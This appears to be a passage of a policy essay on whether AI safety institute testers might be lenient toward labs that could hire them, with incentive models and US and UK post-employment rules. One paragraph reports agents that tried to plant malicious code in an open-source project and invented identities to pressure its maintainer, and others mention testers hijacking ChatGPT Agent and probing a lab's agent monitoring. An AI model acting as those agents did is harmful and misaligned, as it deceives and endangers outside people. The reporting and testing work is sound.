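Leniency is worth more to a firm when the official has legal power over it. A lenient patent examiner gives a firm a patent it would not otherwise have, while a lenient evaluator gives a lab much less, because the lab could release the model anyway. Labs should therefore have less reason to reward leniency. A bad report can still lead to awkward headlines and questions from ministers, and it would matter more if testing became compulsory. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require licensed independent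 bodies to assess large developers every six months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

Discretion makes it easier for testers to do a lab a favour, and secrecy makes the favour harder to detect. A short list of potential employers and a large pay gap both give testers more reason to please the labs. But how testers would try to please a lab depends largely on what it looks for when hiring. If labs want people who are good at finding flaws, a small job market and high pay could make testers stricter.

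### The case for expecting leniency

The more employers a tester could work for, the less they gain by doing one lab a favour, because a good reputation helps with all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going easy on a lab raises the tester's chance of an offer there by 6 percentage points but lowers it by 1 point at every other employer, because they conclude that the tester misses things. With three possible employers, the changes add up to a gain of 4 points. With seven they cancel out, and with 20 they add up to a loss of 13 points.

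A small job market may make leniency more tempting, but the evidence is mixed, and leniency can evidently occur in a large market too. Kempf's credit analysts had many banks to choose from, and accuracy helped their careers more than optimism did, as the example predicts. Patent examiners also had many potential employers, but they still did favours. Tabakovic and Wollmann list 22 law firms that each hired at least eight examiners.

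The small number of labs also makes the reassuring averages for credit analysts and SEC lawyers a poor guide to how testers would behave. A credit analyst could favour one bank and still be accurate on average, because most of the analyst's ratings would be of other firms. A tester whose models all come from three labs, any of which might offer a job, would be assessing a possible future employer every time.

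People who can test AI models have a growing number of possible employers. Kalkar and colleagues report that an Illinois law will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. Those auditors will need people who can test models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 12,500 jobs in Britain's AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for other organisations. But an auditor that needs labs as clients may not want to hire someone the labs dislike. SEC lawyers are in a similar position, since nearly all their outside job prospects are with lawyers who defend clients against the SEC.

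Pay in shares creates a different problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that many experts in the field own equity in those companies. If a tester still holds $500,000 of shares from an old job at a lab, and a harsh finding would lower their value by 2%, reporting it would cost the tester $10,000, whether or not they want to return to the lab. The effect on testers who have yet to join a lab is less clear. If the lab offers recruits a fixed dollar amount in shares, a lower share price before they arrive gives them more shares. For these testers, equity matters mainly because it can make the future job worth more.

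None of the studies of regulators tests whether a bigger pay gap produces more leniency. Patent examiners did favours for firms when the gap was fairly narrow, and did more when the firms were hiring. A researcher might therefore learn more by studying a hiring freeze at a lab than by studying its salaries.

Unpublished judgements should also make leniency easier. After evaluating more than 30 models over two years, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The tested lab may therefore be the only potential employer that has read a tester's report. Other labs can't be impressed by work they haven't seen, whereas any bank could look up a credit analyst's ratings.

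Bank examiners are a useful check on this argument because their grades are also confidential. The comparison of state and federal examiners gives no reason to think that secrecy alone leads to individual favours, though it could have missed them.

Unlike patent firms and banks, labs can also stop cooperating with the people who test their models. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. In September 2026, Anthropic declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to the British institute, the journalist Ross Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

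That episode is weak evidence that labs punish tough testers, because the White House had asked the labs to withhold new models. Fear of losing access could still make an institute lenient, much as Leaver's utility regulators may have tried to keep interest groups quiet. But that kind of leniency would not support the rent-seeking hypothesis.

### The case against

Labs have good reasons to hire people who find flaws. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises what OpenAI and Anthropic said in October 2025 about government testers' findings in their systems. The American centre found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Its testers combined ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and their attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The British institute found more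 than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic redesigned part of its defences after tests by both institutes. OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

The studies of SEC lawyers and credit analysts support this argument, since employers in both cases recruited people with strong records. But the SEC lawyers' new employers profit from strict enforcement, whereas an AI tester who joins a lab is joining a company under examination. The credit analysts are a closer match to AI testers, and they showed signs of favouring the banks that later hired them.

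Labs also welcome some findings more than others. A vulnerability that engineers can fix before release improves the product and saves the lab embarrassment, while a danger that nobody knows how to fix might delay a lucrative launch. A tester can demonstrate skill by finding fixable flaws and still avoid reporting dangers that have no known fix. The human capital hypothesis could therefore correctly predict how hard testers search for flaws but not how they judge the model overall.

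This is more of a concern for risks that people disagree about. According to Irving's *Reflections on AISI*, developers and testers largely agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, so the institute can concentrate on breaking the safeguards, and a successful break is hard to dispute. But people disagree widely about whether and how humans might lose control of AI. A mild conclusion about that risk could be an honest opinion, and it would be hard to prove otherwise.

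Another argument against leniency is that someone else can rerun the tests. The British institute's testing software, Inspect, is open source, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. If a second team gets a much worse result, the first will have to explain the difference. In the restaurant example, even a modest rise in the chance of detection made leniency unprofitable.

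A second team can rerun only the tests it knows about, though, and it needs the same model. Labs update their models often and don't always keep the old version available to testers. A test that was never run also leaves no result to check, much as the SEC's dropped inquiries left no court case.

Teamwork should help as well. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, and a tester who wanted to soften a report might have to get the change past colleagues. Cox and Thomas found that several levels of review at the SEC made rent-seeking by ordinary staff much less likely. By contrast, patent examiners work alone, and their supervisors usually approve their decisions. Colleagues are a weaker safeguard if they all hope to work for the same three labs. A director can also still set priorities that no team member can overrule.

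Outside evaluators sometimes work in much smaller groups. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a single employee of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic, looking for weaknesses in how it monitors its own AI agents. That employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, so working alone among possible future colleagues doesn't always make an evaluator timid.

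Finally, many testers seem to have joined because they worry about AI. Irving writes that he had never worked anywhere "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously", and staff accept less money than they could earn elsewhere. None of the studies of other agencies measures this motive, so the argument depends on the testimony of Irving, a former insider who was also encouraging people to apply.

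Concern about risk doesn't necessarily make a lab job less attractive, either. Labs employ safety researchers, and someone who wants to prevent a disaster may think, as Irving once did, that most safety work belongs inside the companies building the models. Such a person might badly want the job even if they care little about the salary.

In August 2026 the British institute disclosed an incident that was unflattering to two likely employers of its staff, Anthropic and OpenAI. During a test, agents built on the companies' models had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and had invented online identities to press the person running the project to accept it, as Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The disclosure is evidence that staff are not generally timid towards likely employers. But the agents had acted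 against real people outside the institute, who might have made the incident public themselves. As with the SEC's best-publicised scandals, staff therefore had little opportunity to do the companies a quiet favour.

Testers probably have good career reasons to look hard for flaws that a lab can fix, and weaker ones to conclude that a model is too dangerous to release. The studies of other agencies can't show whether the prospect of a job affects whether testers reach that conclusion.

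### Where leniency could hide

A tester who wanted to help a lab could start by choosing favourable tests. If a lab has spent months strengthening its defences against biological misuse, a tester who spends most of the available time on those defences will probably write a fairly positive report. Using that time to test whether the model deceives its users might have led to a less positive one. But the choice of tests can also have an innocent explanation. Britain's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the August incident and could resume most testing only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Any model it tested in between would have had a lighter examination, regardless of where the tester hoped to work.

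Effort is harder to see than the choice of test. Testers draw out a model's abilities by improving its instructions, giving it better tools and letting it try again, which the field calls elicitation. METR found that on some tasks elicitation changed the results much more than switching to a different version of the model did, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) recounts. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. The chance of seeing at least one success is:

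1 − 0.98ⁿ

where n is the number of attempts. With 100 attempts the chance is 87%, but with 10 it is only 18%. A tester who stopped at 10 could truthfully write that the model had not completed the task.

Evaluators could also favour a lab through their choice of words. "The safeguards withstood six hours of expert attack" and "the safeguards failed after six hours" can describe the same test, but a minister would probably react to them differently. Labs may also ask for changes. For evaluators who work inside a company, Charnock and colleagues recommend letting the lab remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. They also recommend that the evaluator control the text and state whether anything removed was important to the conclusions.

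A report can also arrive too late. The institutes can't stop a release, so a warning sent the day after a launch is much less useful than one sent the week before. The lab may also be responsible for the delay, since Kalkar and colleagues cite complaints that developers give outside evaluators very little time.

A tester can also say nothing about a worrying result, or leave it in an appendix that few people read. Silence is especially hard to interpret at the American centre, which has stopped publishing its reports, because outsiders can't tell whether a tester, a manager or the White House decided to withhold a result.

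### What interviews add

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews about industry influence on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in January and February 2024. The interviewees came from Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation. The researchers didn't approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI, and the list of interviewees' roles includes no government testers.

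The experts disagreed about the revolving door. Several pointed out that AI companies were already hiring lobbying firms staffed by former congressional aides. Two people at think tanks thought the revolving door was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to become one when AI regulation took effect. An executive at an advocacy group compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible experts either had ties to industry or would look for a job there after government. Another interviewee thought staff might eventually move between government and industry as much as they do in the defence sector, since the interpretation of one line of law could decide whether a company survived.

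These predictions mostly concern people who write or enforce binding rules. One interviewee expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules, because of that person's contacts. This is close to what Brezis and Cariolle call bureaucratic capital. AI evaluators have less of it to offer employers, although they do know how their institute tests models.

The experts were more worried about other kinds of influence. They raised agenda-setting, which includes companies persuading officials to adopt the industry's measures of safety, in 15 of the 17 interviews. A tester who judges a model by the lab's preferred measure could be lenient without wanting anything from the lab. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry. But one described asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference whether they had ever been affiliated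 with DeepMind, and a large share had.

Most of the interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Their views are informed opinion, given when the American institute was only months old, so they are weak evidence of how its staff behave now.

Later research hasn't filled the gap. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) drew on interviews with ten people, most of whom developed or ran evaluations, but they worked for companies, nonprofits, universities and a civil society group, not for a government. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a 2026 study identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in AI policy, but it analysed news articles. No published study appears to have asked institute staff whether they hope to work at a lab or have seen a colleague soften a report.

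### Why the patent study can't simply be repeated

The patent study is the obvious model for a study of AI evaluators. The main obstacle is the number of decisions. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is:

16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the usual rate of favourable decisions and d is the gap the researcher wants to detect. The factor of 16 corresponds to about an 80% chance of finding a real gap of that size at the normal 5% significance level. With the patent study's base rate of 67% and a gap of 10 percentage points, a study would need 16 × 0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 0.1², or about 350, decisions about future employers and as many about other labs. To find the 8.5-point gap in the strictest patent comparison, it would need about 490 in each group.

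The British institute evaluated about 15 models a year in its first two years. At that rate, it would take 47 years to collect 700 decisions. Even with an unlimited number of decisions about other labs, the study would still need about 175 about testers' future employers. Collecting those would take nearly 12 years, even if every model came from a lab that later hired its tester.

By comparison, Chicago Booth reports that about 1,000 patent examiners left to become practitioners in the period studied, after handling roughly 70 applications each. Yet the margin of error around the 8.5-point estimate ran from about 3 to 14 points. The rule of thumb treats every decision as independent, but decisions by one examiner, or about one firm, tend to resemble each other. A study of a few testers and three or four labs would have this problem more severely.

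A researcher could count separate judgements instead of whole models. If testers make 20 judgements about each of 15 models, that produces 300 a year. But a model with weak safeguards will probably do badly on many of them. If judgements about the same model have a correlation of 0.3 (another invented figure), the 300 contain only as much information as this many independent ones:

300 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 45

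The study would then take about 16 years, which is better than 47 but still too long to be useful.

Tabakovic and Wollmann had two other advantages. Patent applications were assigned to examiners almost at random, whereas an institute would sensibly give the biology tests to a biologist. Each application also received a clear yes or no, while a team's report on a model may contain dozens of qualified conclusions.

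It would also be hard to establish a baseline for each lab. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A lab's average over several years would therefore mix very different systems. There is no ready equivalent of patent citations for checking afterwards whether a favourable judgement was deserved. Flaws that outsiders find after release might serve as a measure, but more people look for flaws in popular models.

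### Tests that could work

An institute could learn more about whether future jobs influence its testers, without testing more models, by having a second person grade the transcripts that most tests produce. These transcripts record what the model wrote and did. The second grader wouldn't know which lab made the model or what the first tester concluded. The institute could then check whether the first tester graded more generously than the second, and whether the difference is larger for labs where the first tester might want to work.

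Suppose both people score each transcript for danger from 0 to 10, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2 points. To detect whether testers are half a point more generous to likely employers, the study would need 16 × 2² ÷ 0.5², or 256 transcripts from likely employers' models and 256 from other labs' models. That is realistic because one model can generate many transcripts. But the result would mainly describe the few testers involved, so an institute would have to repeat the exercise with many staff before drawing conclusions about testers in general.

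Blinding would be imperfect because experienced testers may recognise a model from its style. The second grader should therefore guess which lab made each model, and the researcher should check whether correct guesses change the results. The second grader would also see only the tests that the first person ran, so a separate team would have to test some of the models from scratch to catch a poor choice of tests or a lack of effort. Choosing three of the 15 models at random each year would keep the cost down, and testers who didn't know in advance which three would have reason to be thorough with all of them.

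Keeping a log would cost less. Before testing begins, the team would record which tests it plans to run and how many attempts each will get. It would then save every run, every draft of the report and every comment from the lab, with dates and names. If the plan called for 100 attempts and the tester stopped at 10, the log would show it. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports disclose some similar information, including the testers' access, time and resources, and their earlier relationships with the developer.

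A researcher could then ask people who don't know the lab's identity whether each edit made the report milder or harsher. Some milder edits will be legitimate, such as those correcting a mistake the lab pointed out. Anything that happens before the first draft is harder to deal with, because staff who know that someone will read their drafts may settle the difficult points in conversation, as patent examiners and lawyers can on the phone.

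The most direct test of motive would compare the same tester's scores before and after a lab first raises the possibility of a job. Suppose a tester's scores are 0.2 points more generous than a blind grader's before that conversation and 0.9 points more generous afterwards. Over the same months, the gap for colleagues testing the same models grows from 0.2 to 0.3 points. The tester's gap has grown by 0.7 points and the colleagues' by 0.1. The 0.6-point difference would be hard to explain by the tester's temperament or a change in the models.

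It would be best to study cases in which the lab first raised the idea of a job, because a tester who asks for one may do so after being impressed by the lab's model. Even then, some testers will have hoped for an offer long before the lab approached them, so their scores might not change at all. The sample would also be small, as it was when deHaan and colleagues compared SEC lawyers' earlier and final cases. It would help to pool data from the British and American institutes and the bodies that Cavanaugh and Camilleri say exist in ten other countries, if they all scored transcripts in the same way.

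A well-run institute would also take testers off a lab's models as soon as job talks began, so researchers would have no later scores to compare. They could use scores from the period between a lab's first approach and the tester's disclosure of it, but most of that data would come from the testers who waited longest to disclose.

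## Post-employment rules for institute staff

American testers have to stop working on a lab's models once they start looking for a job there, but most could join that lab the day after they leave the government. Britain can make its testers wait before they join a lab, but it did not do so in any of the published moves to Anthropic described below.

### The American rules

The American testing centre, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, whose employees may not work on anything that will directly and predictably affect the finances of a company with which they are seeking a job. The department's ethics office explains this rule, which rests on section 208 of the federal criminal code and related regulations, in *Seeking Non-Federal Employment* (2026).

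Staff count as seeking employment once they send a CV or give a recruiter any reply short of an outright rejection. This ends when either side says no, or when two months pass without a response to the CV. A tester who sends a CV to a lab on 1 March and hears nothing must stay off that lab's models until 1 May, unless a supervisor permits the work after consulting an ethics official. Once the two sides are negotiating, that permission no longer counts, and continuing the work may be a crime.

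A tester who hopes for a job at a lab but has contacted nobody doesn't count as seeking one under the rule, and can go on testing the lab's models for years. The rule also depends on self-reporting, and only staff who file public financial disclosures, mostly senior people, must report negotiations in writing within three business days. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notice of disqualification when seeking employment*, at least one other federal agency requires anyone who has to step aside to give written notice, and its ethics official then tells the supervisor.

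A voluntary test also may not affect a lab's finances "directly and predictably" in the way that granting a patent does, because the test produces a confidential report that can't stop a release. A cautious ethics official would probably still assume that it does.

Prosecutors have brought cases when the evidence was clear, but an official who silently hopes for a job leaves no written record of it. *Where Seeking, Negotiating and the STOCK Act Merge* (2014), a presentation by the Office of Government Ethics, describes a human resources director at the Federal Emergency Management Agency who accepted a job with the Gallup Organization while overseeing its consulting work. He asked Gallup to date the offer letter as if it had come after he left. He received two years' probation and a ban from future government contracts, and paid $40,000 to settle a separate whistleblower case.

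Section 207 limits whom former staff may contact after they leave, but not where they may work. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026), they may never represent someone else to the government on a matter involving specific parties that they worked on. For two years, the same ban covers matters under their responsibility in their final year. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

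An evaluation of one company's model would probably count as such a matter, while general guidance on testing would not. The ban lasts only as long as the matter does, so if ethics officials treat each model as a separate matter, a "lifetime" ban could end when the lab retires the model. Former staff may also help behind the scenes. A former tester could prepare a lab for the centre's next evaluation while a colleague communicates with the centre, provided the tester doesn't use any non-public information.

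Senior staff whose basic pay is at least $197,220 are now banned from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave. IFP assumed pay of $195,200 for the centre's technical staff, just below that threshold. For the purposes of the ban, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) treats the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent, as a separate agency. A former senior manager could therefore lobby the rest of the Commerce Department on matters they had not handled. The ban wouldn't cover the White House either, even though the centre informally reports to it.

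In one respect, US law is stricter about a move to the British institute than about a move to a lab. For a year after leaving office, a former senior official may not help a foreign government influence the US government, even without contacting officials directly.

Congress seems to have foreseen that the one-year contact ban could deter specialists. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials* allows an agency to request a waiver for a particular post if the ban would make it unduly hard to find qualified people and the waiver would not create an opening for undue influence.

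### The ban on bank examiners

American law sometimes restricts which jobs former officials can take. Officials involved in a purchase of more than $10 million may have to wait a year before taking any pay from the contractor, but that would rarely apply at a centre whose whole annual budget is $10 million. A closer model is the one-year restriction on the jobs senior bank examiners can take after leaving, which Congress created in 2004 (Federal Register, *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners*, 2005).

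The FDIC's *One-Year Restriction on Post-Employment Activities of Senior Examiners* (2005), in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers examiners who have continuing lead responsibility for a bank, deal with its staff routinely, and spend a substantial part of their time on it. If they did this for at least two months of their final year, they may not take pay from that bank or its parent company for a year after leaving. Examiners who break the rule can be fined up to $250,000, banned from working at any insured bank for up to five years, or both. The head of the FDIC can waive the restriction case by case.

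An examiner can serve most of the waiting period while still at the agency. Someone who moves to other work there eleven months before leaving will have spent only one month of the final year on the bank, and can join it the day after leaving. Nearly a year still passes between the last inspection and the new job, and the examiner does useful work for the agency in the meantime.

The same wording would not cover many AI testers. A biologist who checks every lab's models for biological misuse doesn't have lead responsibility for any one company. A broader rule, covering every lab whose models a person had tested, might bar that biologist from working at any frontier lab, whereas a bank examiner under the existing rule can still work for any other bank.

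### The British rules

Britain's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* apply to every civil servant who leaves for an outside job. Their first stated aim is to avoid reasonable concern that the hope of a future job might influence officials in their duties. This concern is close to the rent-seeking hypothesis.

Below the most senior grades, staff need permission to take a new job only if they meet one of seven conditions. Almost any tester who moved to a lab after testing its models and its rivals' would meet two of these, having had official dealings with the lab in the past two years and access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors. The rules apply for two years after members of the Senior Civil Service leave, and normally for one year after other staff leave. Departments can extend the one year to two for particular roles in exceptional cases, so the government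 could cover junior testers for longer without new legislation.

The department can approve the move, attach conditions, impose a wait or advise the person not to take the job. In its *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* guidance, the Cabinet Office also expects people not to work in a sector for which they had regulatory or commercial responsibility. The institute isn't a regulator, so that expectation may not apply to its testers.

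The guidance also treats a return to a former profession as a mitigating factor. This makes sense when the concern is contacts and know-how, which the person had before joining the government. It makes less sense when the concern is leniency, because a tester who hopes to return to a lab has at least as much reason to please it as one who has never worked there.

Departments publish decisions only for the Senior Civil Service (roughly deputy directors and above). If a junior tester moved from the institute to a lab, the public wouldn't find out whether the move was subject to strict conditions or none.

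The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases until it closed on 13 October 2025. Former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and officials at director-general level and above apply to the Civil Service Commission, according to *ACOBA's closure* (2025). Departments still decide everyone else's cases, as they did before, so the change makes little direct difference to testers. It could help indirectly, because the Civil Service Commission (2025) has said it will give further information about audits of departments' work on these cases.

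DSIT decided two of the cases described below, those of Daisy McGregor and James Lowe, but it may not decide future ones. A letter to the institute's director shows that by September 2026 the minister for AI was working from the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

Breaches lead mainly to embarrassment. When an organisation announced a role for Viscount Camrose before ACOBA had advised on it, the committee reported the breach to the government and said it would publish the correspondence, according to Doverty's *Letter to Viscount Camrose*. The rules may also have a gap. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that the institute hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded them straight back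 to the same job.

### Conditions for four people who joined Anthropic

The government has published conditions for several people who went to Anthropic. None of them is known to have tested models.

| | Job at Anthropic | Gap after leaving office | Limits on government contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy McGregor, deputy director for international AI policy | External affairs | 18 days | None allowed for three months; one-year lobbying ban with exceptions |
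| James Lowe, head of AI engineering | Technical staff | 1 day | No published lobbying ban |
| Liam Booth-Smith, chief of staff at No. 10 | External affairs | Over 11 months | For two years, only if the government makes contact |
| Rishi Sunak, Prime Minister | Part-time senior adviser | About 14 months | For two years, may not lobby or initiate contact |

All four must also keep privileged information to themselves. The two-year limits ran from the day each man left office, so Sunak's had only about ten months left when ACOBA advised him.

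DSIT's *business appointment rules advice 2025* lists broad exceptions for McGregor. They covered sharing Anthropic's research, building relationships with the government, and working on every part of the government's cooperation agreement with the company. That agreement includes close work with AISI on evaluating AI capabilities and security risks, according to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak. Three months after leaving, McGregor could therefore represent Anthropic in dealings with the institute that tests its models.

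Lowe's conditions may be lighter because the job is technical and involves little lobbying. But DSIT's *business appointment rules advice 2026* (2026) records one-year lobbying bans for a head of AI incubation who became an engineer at the Tony Blair Institute and for a communications director who joined the England and Wales Cricket Board. The department doesn't publish its reasons, so it is hard to see why a move to a frontier lab needed lighter conditions. Its record-keeping also looks careless, since the published conditions for an official who joined Universities UK still contain a placeholder where the employer's name should be and give the length of the lobbying ban as "6 months/one year".

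ACOBA considered whether the jobs could be rewards for past favours. It thought Sunak's was not, because the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic. It reached a similar view of Booth-Smith in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025). He had attended one meeting with the company's chief executive, as an observer, and later answered a job advertisement.

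Testers couldn't give the same answer, because their job is to judge particular companies. A department would have to look at the test records to decide whether a lab was rewarding a tester, and that is far more work than checking a diary of meetings.

### Matt Clifford and the limits of recusal

In early September 2026 Matt Clifford, formerly the Prime Minister's AI adviser, joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to continue chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, including AI.

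The business and science department had reviewed and approved the arrangement. Clifford would step back from any ARIA business where a conflict could arise. ARIA bought a commercial licence from Anthropic, but ARIA's executives handled the licence discussions with outside lawyers and kept them from Clifford, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), committee chair Chi Onwurah called Matt Clifford's role at Anthropic while he chaired Aria a "clear conflict of interest". She asked the minister whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to manage. Clifford resigned on 7 September, five days after joining Anthropic. Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, reported that he had agreed to stay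 until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. The conflict was therefore due to continue for two months after he resigned.

Nobody alleged that Clifford had done anything improper. But the chair of an agency influences its general direction, and can't recuse themselves from that as they could from a single case. A decision to spend more on AI and less on neurotechnology could help Anthropic even if it didn't mention the company. The directors of an AI safety institute would have the same problem if they discussed jobs with a lab, since they decide which risks their staff examine.

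Secrecy about the safeguards made things worse. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), MPs had to ask what the safeguards were and what criteria the department had used to judge them sufficient. If the department had published its assessment alongside the appointment, MPs might still have been dissatisfied, but they could have debated its contents.

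A tester who is negotiating a job with a lab is an easier case, because the tester still has only one employer and can hand over a specific piece of work. But in a small industry, handing over that work doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. A tester who had stepped aside from evaluating Anthropic's models could still help Anthropic by judging OpenAI's models harshly.

### What each rule changes

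| Rule | Leniency before departure | Use of contacts afterwards | Use of confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal during job talks | Removes the opportunity once talks start | No effect | Limits what the person learns late on |
| Lobbying or contact ban | Little effect on technical staff | Restricts it | No direct effect |
| Ban on using privileged information | No effect | No effect | Forbids it, but breaches are hard to spot |
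| Employment ban or waiting period | Reduces the reward | Delays it | Gives the information time to go stale |

The British and American rules mostly concern the two right-hand columns. A lobbying ban can still affect how officials behave before they leave if employers hire them for their contacts, which may be why insurance commissioners became stricter when states tightened their post-employment laws. But a lobbying ban matters little to a lab that hires a tester to find flaws, because the lab doesn't need that person to lobby ministers. An employment ban reduces what the tester stands to gain from doing the lab a favour, but it also limits the job options of testers who would never have done one.

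### Bans of 3, 12 and 24 months

Suppose a tester earns £100,000 at an institute and a lab would pay £300,000. The tester is looking four years ahead, so an immediate move is worth £800,000 more than staying. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

A ban that covers every lab uses up part of the four years, during which the tester earns £100,000 somewhere else. The lab may also lose interest. Assume a 95% chance that it still wants the tester after 3 months, 70% after 12 and 40% after 24. With a 12-month ban, the offer is worth three years of extra pay at a 70% chance:

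3 × £200,000 × 0.70 = £420,000

Going easy on the lab raises the tester's chance of an offer by 5 percentage points. It also has an expected cost of £25,000, of which £15,000 comes from a 10% chance of losing £150,000 through dismissal and £10,000 from damage to the tester's reputation. The last column of the table is for an honest recruit, who would do no favours but has a 30% chance of a lab offer one day.

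| Length of ban | Value of an offer | Gain from leniency | Expected loss to an honest recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £800,000 | £40,000 | £0 |
| 3 months | £712,500 | £35,600 | £26,300 |
| 12 months | £420,000 | £21,000 | £114,000 |
| 24 months | £160,000 | £8,000 | £192,000 |

The tester profits from leniency whenever the gain exceeds £25,000, so the 12-month ban deters it but the 3-month ban doesn't. Extending the ban to 24 months would cost the honest recruit another £78,000 without changing this tester's decision. If the recruit stays for three years, the institute would need to pay them about £38,000 more a year to make up for the 12-month ban.

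A lobbying ban would only slightly reduce the tester's incentive to be lenient. Even if it reduced the tester's pay at the lab by 3%, about the share Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated for the SEC, the gain from leniency would fall only from £40,000 to £38,200.

The result depends heavily on how quickly labs lose interest in hiring a former tester. If the lab would hold the job open for as long as necessary, the gain under a 12-month ban would be £30,000 and leniency would still pay. A lab could also offer a signing bonus to make up for the wait, and might consider it worth the money if it wanted future testers to see that it rewarded their predecessors.

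### Disclosure and recusal

An institute could require testers to report any talk of a job within a few days, whoever started it. Under the British rules, people should approach their human resources department early, but they only have to do so before they commit to the job, when the talks are largely over. The American three-day notice is a better model, and extending it to all testers would take very little effort.

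Testers might still not report job talks with labs, for fear that a manager would sideline them over a job they may never get. Letting them report to an ethics official instead would help. The institute could also require labs, in its testing agreements, to report any approaches they make to testers, so that hiding one would take both the tester and the lab. Someone might still try to arrange that, as the emergency agency official did by asking for a misdated letter. Disclosure also can't reveal that a tester privately hopes for a lab job.

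Recusal could then be automatic, without a supervisor having to decide whether the conflict mattered. This could be difficult at a small institute, which may have only one person who can run a particular test. Training a second person would be expensive, but the institute needs one anyway because the first may leave.

Automatic recusal would also let labs remove a tough tester by approaching them about a job just before a test. The American rule limits this, because a tester who refuses outright isn't seeking the job and can continue testing. A clause forbidding labs to recruit from a team while it is testing their model would prevent the remaining cases, though testers might reasonably resent losing the opportunity.

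### Paid leave before a move

The British rules already allow departments to pay someone who has to wait before taking a job. Departments should first look for other government work for the person, and must consult the Cabinet Office before paying anyone to stay at home. In the example, the tester found another job at £100,000 during the ban. Paid leave would guarantee that income even if the tester couldn't find other work.

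Paid leave for departing staff would cost AISI little, though it may look absurd for taxpayers to support someone who is about to triple their pay. Three months' leave for ten testers on £100,000 would cost £250,000, against a budget of roughly £80 million. The share would be larger at the American centre, where a year's leave for three people on $195,200 would take nearly 6% of the budget.

Moving departing staff to other work would be cheaper than a waiting period, as the bank examiners' rule shows. A departing tester could write open-source tests or train a successor without seeing any more of the labs' unreleased models. Neither arrangement would undo a favour the tester did before giving notice. Both protect information better than they prevent leniency, unless the wait is long enough to reduce the value of the future job.

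### Limits on shares

An institute can require new staff to sell their shares in labs, as DSIT did with Ian Hogarth. In the United States, owning a company's stock can already disqualify an official from working on its contracts.

Shares in a private company may be difficult to sell, and a recruit from a lab might have to give up a large sum to join the government. The government could fix the value of the shares on the day the person joins, as Hogarth's arrangement did, and keep the person from working on that lab's models until the shares are sold. Some people will still decide that they would have to give up too much, and they may be the ones who know most about how labs work.

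A government could forbid staff from accepting shares in a lab for a year or two after they leave the institute. This would weaken a tester's interest in the lab's share price, but it wouldn't make a job there much less attractive, because the lab could pay more in cash instead.

### Higher pay

Better pay reduces the temptation by narrowing the gap. In the example with no ban, the institute would have to pay £175,000 for the gain from leniency to fall to its £25,000 cost. For 100 technical staff, that would add £7.5 million a year, or about 9% of AISI's budget.

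Most of that money would go to people who were never going to do a lab a favour, and labs could respond by raising their own offers. But higher pay would also help the institute recruit and keep staff, whereas a ban makes both harder. In America, anyone whose basic pay rose to $197,220 would come under the one-year contact ban, though for most technical staff that would be a minor inconvenience.

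### Second reviewers

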